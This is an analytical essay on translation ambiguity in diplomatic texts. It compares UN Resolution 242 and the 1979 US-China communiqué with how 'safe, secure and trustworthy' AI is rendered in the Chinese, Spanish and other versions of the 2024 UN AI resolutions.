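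The UN Security Council unanimously adopted resolution 242 on 22 November 1967, five months after the Six-Day War. The English version calls for the withdrawal of Israeli forces "from territories occupied in the ...", while the French says *des territoires occupés*. *The Tricky UN Resolution on Middle East Peace*, an article on the Lebanese news site Naharnet, explains that *des* means "of the" and so covers all the occupied territories, whereas the English leaves open which ones. If Israel had returned Sinai and kept the Golan Heights, it could have claimed to comply with the English version but would have struggled to claim the same of the French.

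French usually needs an article where English can omit one, so the translators may not have given *des* much thought. They could have kept the vagueness by writing *de territoires occupés*.

The UN Security Council's official record, *1382nd Meeting* (1967), shows that governments explained their readings of the draft resolution on the day of the vote. Before the vote, India's delegate said India understood the draft to require withdrawal from "all the territories", and listed them. Afterwards, Israel's foreign minister, Abba Eban, replied that negotiators had discussed such details at length and deliberately left them out. France's delegate then relied on the French text, calling it "equally authentic with the English" and free of any ambiguity about withdrawal.

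English and French were the Council's only working languages at the time. *The Authoritativeness of the English and French Texts* (1977), a note in the *American Journal of International Law*, challenges the view that the English text should take precedence because the draft was in English. But it also finds that the Council's records do not show whether members intended a total or partial withdrawal.

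The dispute has continued for decades. An article from the Jerusalem Center for Public Affairs, an Israeli research institute, argues that the resolution does not call for Israel to leave all the territories. Lynk (2007) argues in *Conceived in Law* that the ambiguity's most lasting effect was to let Israel claim compliance while keeping the land it valued most.

### "Acknowledges" and *chengren*

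The United States and China established diplomatic relations on 1 January 1979 through a joint communiqué. In the English text (American Institute in Taiwan, *Joint Communique*, 1979), the United States "recognizes" the government in Beijing as the sole legal government of China but only "acknowledges" the Chinese position that there is one China and Taiwan is part of it. Washington wanted to be able to acknowledge that position without agreeing with it.

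The communiqué's Chinese text uses *chengren* (承认) for both "recognise" and "acknowledge". *Chengren* can mean "acknowledge" or "admit", but it is also the standard diplomatic word for "recognise". A Chinese reader could think the United States had accepted China's claim to Taiwan in the same way it had accepted the government in Beijing. This is a merged rendering, like the use of *anquan* for both "safety" and "security".

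The White House learned of the problem late. *A translation problem in the Joint Communique* (Oksenberg, 1979), a secret memorandum by a China specialist on the National Security Council staff, reported that Washington had worked entirely from the English text and had not seen the Chinese translation before the announcement. The 1972 Shanghai communiqué had translated "acknowledge" as *renshi dao* (认识到), "to be aware of". American diplomats in Beijing noticed the stronger word in the new communiqué on 15 December 1978, the day it was released. They did not report it, partly because Chinese officials assured them that the change had no substantive significance and several dictionaries supported this.

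Oksenberg proposed a reply in case anyone raised the matter:

- Both governments had worked from the English text.
- The United States had signed no documents, and its view was "expressed in the English".
- Britain had accepted *chengren* in its own communiqué with China and also translated it as "acknowledge".

Deputy Secretary of State Warren Christopher similarly told a Senate hearing that the United States regarded the English text as binding, according to the encyclopedia article *Joint Communiqué on the Establishment of Diplomatic Relations*. Chinese officials still quote the Chinese text, which uses *chengren*.

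The wording still matters. Brookings' *One China Policy Primer* (2017) advised the incoming Trump administration never to state, as the US position, that Taiwan is part of China. If Washington had accepted China's claim, it would be much harder to defend American arms sales to Taiwan, which included 150 F-16 fighters in 1992, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China/Taiwan* (2011).

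### A test for the AI texts

Both disputes meet three conditions, which together make a reasonable test for the AI texts:

- The language versions differ on a point that governments dispute.
- A government relies on the wording of one version.
- Something practical depends on which wording prevails.

A difference between versions does not by itself mean that governments have acted on different readings. The Spanish version of paragraph 5 of the March 2024 resolution mistakenly has "international law" instead of "international human rights law". The error changes the meaning, but no government seems to have used it.

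The test can detect only public conduct. A ministry that privately reads *anquan* broadly but never mentions the UN text leaves no evidence for outsiders to find. If the test finds no governments acting on different readings, officials may still understand the texts differently.

The AI texts do not clearly meet the first condition. Governments disagree about whether AI safety should include control of political content, and that disagreement concerns *anquan* as a translation of "safe". But *anquan* is a fair translation, so the Chinese version is not clearly wrong there. The clearest mismatch is *kekao* (可靠), "reliable", for "secure", and no government has publicly disputed that translation.

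### What governments said at the UN

Governments could have recorded a different reading in an explanation of position, a statement of up to ten minutes that a delegate may make after the General Assembly adopts a text.

In March 2024 the United States stated for the record that it understood technology transfer to be voluntary, but did not say how it understood "safe" or "secure". According to the UN General Assembly record (A/78/PV.63), Ambassador Linda Thomas-Greenfield told members that the draft "cements a global consensus" on the common elements of safe, secure and trustworthy AI, and no delegate questioned her claim.

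Mexico is the one possible exception, because the Assembly's president did not let the Mexican delegate explain her government's position. She could not have been planning to object to the shorter Spanish phrase, *seguros y fiables*, because UN editors introduced it only after the meeting.

The evidence for the July meeting is thinner. The UN library lists the meeting's official record, A/78/PV.97, in all six languages as UN General Assembly's *General Assembly official records, 78th session* (2024). The opening summary of the United Nations press release *Worried about Increasing Extreme Violence Worldwide* states that the Assembly stressed that AI systems should be safe, secure and trustworthy, and it mentions no disagreement about the phrase. The summary could easily have left out a short explanation of position, but no such explanation about these adjectives has been found.

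### What they told the public

China came closest to using a resolution against another government. After the July vote, ABC News reported that Ambassador Fu Cong had criticised an American proposal to restrict investment in Chinese AI, computer chips and quantum computing. Fu relied on the resolution's call for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment", and said that the American measures did not foster an inclusive one. He did not base his argument on the words "safe" or "secure", or claim that the Chinese version differed from the English.

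Chinese state media read government language into the July resolution, though not through *anquan*. China Daily told its Chinese readers that the text stressed the principles of putting people first, *zhineng xiangshan* (智能向善) and benefiting humanity. *Zhineng xiangshan*, roughly "AI for good", is a government slogan that does not appear in the UN's Chinese draft. Xinhua's *UNGA adopts China-proposed resolution to enhance int'l cooperation on AI capacity-building* (2024) gave foreign readers much the same summary, with "promoting beneficial intelligence" in place of the slogan. Press summaries like these could make the resolution sound more Chinese, if that was the aim, without any change to the translation.

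France had relied on the French text in 1967, but it had little reason to do so in 2024, since *sûrs, sécurisés et dignes de confiance* keeps all three adjectives. France had also joined 53 other governments and the European Union in a public statement on the proposed resolution on 14 March, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Media Stakeout* (2024). UN staff had apparently not finished the French translation by then.

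Jordan, Morocco and the United Arab Emirates were among the first sponsors of the March resolution. At least nine more Arab states joined before the vote, including Algeria, Egypt and Saudi Arabia. None of them spoke about the resolution at the March meeting, and no Arab government seems to have based an argument on the Arabic wording since.

Russia did not sponsor the March resolution, but it did not ask for a vote on it. No known official Russian statement cites the frequent use of *bezopasnost* (безопасность) in the Russian text.

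The table compares the AI texts with the two older cases.

| Text | Do the versions differ on a disputed point? | Has a government relied on one version? | What depends on the wording? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution 242 | yes, on how much land Israel should leave | yes, France on the French and Israel on the English | control of territory |
| 1979 communiqué | yes, on what the United States accepted about Taiwan | yes, the United States on the English and China on the Chinese | the US position on Taiwan, including arms sales |
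| March 2024 resolution | they differ on "secure", but no government has disputed it | no known case | very little so far |
| July 2024 resolution | they differ on "secure", but no government has disputed it | no known case | possibly access to markets |
| Summit statements | only national, press and other unofficial translations differ | no known case | very little so far |

The July resolution is the most likely source of a future dispute, because its paragraph on business conditions covers only "safe, secure and trustworthy" systems. If a government banned a Chinese chatbot because it was not "secure", China could reply that the Chinese text uses *kekao* ("reliable") for that word and that the chatbot worked reliably. That exchange would meet all three conditions, although China would still have to show that the chatbot was *anquan*.

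### The Spanish comparison

Comparison with Spanish helps separate the effects of wording from those of government policy. *Seguro* covers both "safe" and "secure", as *anquan* can, and the final Spanish version of the March resolution has one adjective fewer than the English. If using one word for both meanings were enough to produce a different commitment, analysts should suspect Spanish-speaking governments of having made one at least as much as they suspect China.

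No analyst seems to have claimed that governments acted on different readings. Twelve Spanish-speaking countries sponsored the March resolution, including Argentina, Chile, Colombia and Spain, and none is known to have cited the adjective missing from the Spanish translation. The Latin American digital rights group Derechos Digitales published a joint civil society statement, *Finding the good in the first UN General Assembly resolution*. Its complaint about "murky definitions" surrounding AI concerns the public discussion of AI in general, not the translation.

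An ambiguous word may matter only when a government has a motive to stretch it. China has one because its AI rules restrict political speech, but most of these governments arguably do not. Cuba is a better comparison. It was among the first sponsors of the July resolution, and its 2021 rules on cybersecurity incidents include "social subversion", so a Cuban official could use *seguro* much as analysts fear a Chinese official might use *anquan*. Analysts have not raised the issue with Cuba either, perhaps because Cuba does not build leading AI models.

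The Spanish comparison suggests that analysts worry about China mainly because of its policies and its importance in AI, and only secondarily because of the translation. An ambiguous word could still be useful to a government that already wanted a broader meaning.

### Other explanations for different policies

Governments that accepted the same AI texts have very different rules. China's measures on generative AI forbid output that incites subversion, while the EU's AI Act bans some uses that governments themselves might want, such as social scoring. At least three factors other than translation could explain these differences.

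The most obvious reason is that the texts are not binding. *The UN General Assembly Adopts U.S.-Led Resolution* notes that the March resolution does not even propose a form of international AI governance. No inspector will check whether a ministry has promoted "secure" AI, so it has little need to defend its policy by quoting the Chinese or Spanish text.

This explanation is incomplete, because governments also argue over the wording of non-binding texts. Oksenberg stressed in his proposed reply that the United States had signed nothing, yet the White House still worried about one Chinese verb. The more important difference is that the 1979 communiqué concerned Taiwan, whereas nobody loses territory when a translator writes "reliable" for "secure", and so far nobody has lost a contract over it.

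The texts are also vague in English. The March resolution defines safe, secure and trustworthy systems without explaining what makes a system secure, so a government that wants room for its own policy already has it in the English text. Resolution 242 was vague in English too. India and Israel disagreed about the English wording before the French delegate mentioned *des territoires*, so the French version did not start the dispute, though it gave one side another argument.

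The strongest explanation is that national policies differed before governments adopted the shared texts. China issued its measures on generative AI in July 2023, almost four months before the Bletchley summit and eight months before the first UN resolution, so its officials could not have based them on a reading of the shared texts. The EU had been working on its AI Act since 2021, and President Biden signed his executive order two days before the Bletchley summit opened.

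China would almost certainly still censor its chatbots even if UN translators had reused the 2030 Agenda's more exact Chinese for "safe and secure". To show that the translation mattered, an analyst would need to find a policy that changed after a text was adopted and that officials justified by the text's wording in their own language, but no example has surfaced.

### Was the ambiguity intended?

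Constructive ambiguity is wording that negotiators deliberately leave open so that parties who disagree can all accept it. It lets them postpone a dispute they cannot settle, in the hope that the dispute will become easier to settle or stop mattering. The risk is that each side will believe, or at least claim, that it won.

Resolution 242 is the classic case, and the evidence of intent is unusually good. Eban told the Security Council that negotiators had deliberately left words out. In 1969 Britain's foreign secretary told the House of Commons that the omission of "all" before "territories" was deliberate. Four diplomats, including Eban and Britain's Lord Caradon, contributed to a 1981 volume on the resolution subtitled "A Case Study in Diplomatic Ambiguity", which *Security Council Resolution 242 at Twenty Five* cites. But all this evidence concerns the English text and does not show that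 anyone intended the French version to mean something different.

The 1979 communiqué is a stronger example of a choice made in translation. The Chinese government was a party to the text, and its Chinese version used a stronger verb than the one from seven years earlier. That looks deliberate, although the assurances to American diplomats and the British precedent make an innocent explanation possible. The United States could have objected when the two governments issued another communiqué in 1982. The English version, published in the American Institute in Taiwan's *Joint Communique* (1982), again uses "acknowledged", and the Chinese version again uses *chengren*. Both sides knew about the difference by then and evidently preferred to leave it in place.

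The March 2024 AI resolution also refers to technology transfer "on mutually agreed terms", which looks like constructive ambiguity. Developing countries can read the phrase as a promise of help, while richer countries can read it as protection for companies that do not want to share their technology. This ambiguity is already in the English text, and the United States thought it important enough to record its own reading, which it did not do for "safe, secure and trustworthy".

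There is no comparable evidence for *kekao*. When UN translators chose it in March 2024, they were not replacing a more exact Chinese version of the same phrase, as the Chinese government did with *renshi dao*. Such differences can arise without a political motive, as when the Spanish editors removed a word for "secure" and no government appeared to benefit. If Chinese diplomats noticed *kekao* and left it alone, they took advantage of a word that UN translators had chosen.

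China and Russia have also openly asked for a broader idea of security. In 2011 they and two Central Asian governments proposed a code of conduct for "information security" at the UN. In the English text, they called on states to curb information that incites "terrorism, secessionism or extremism" or undermines other countries' stability. Western governments could see what the proposal meant from the English alone, and they opposed it.
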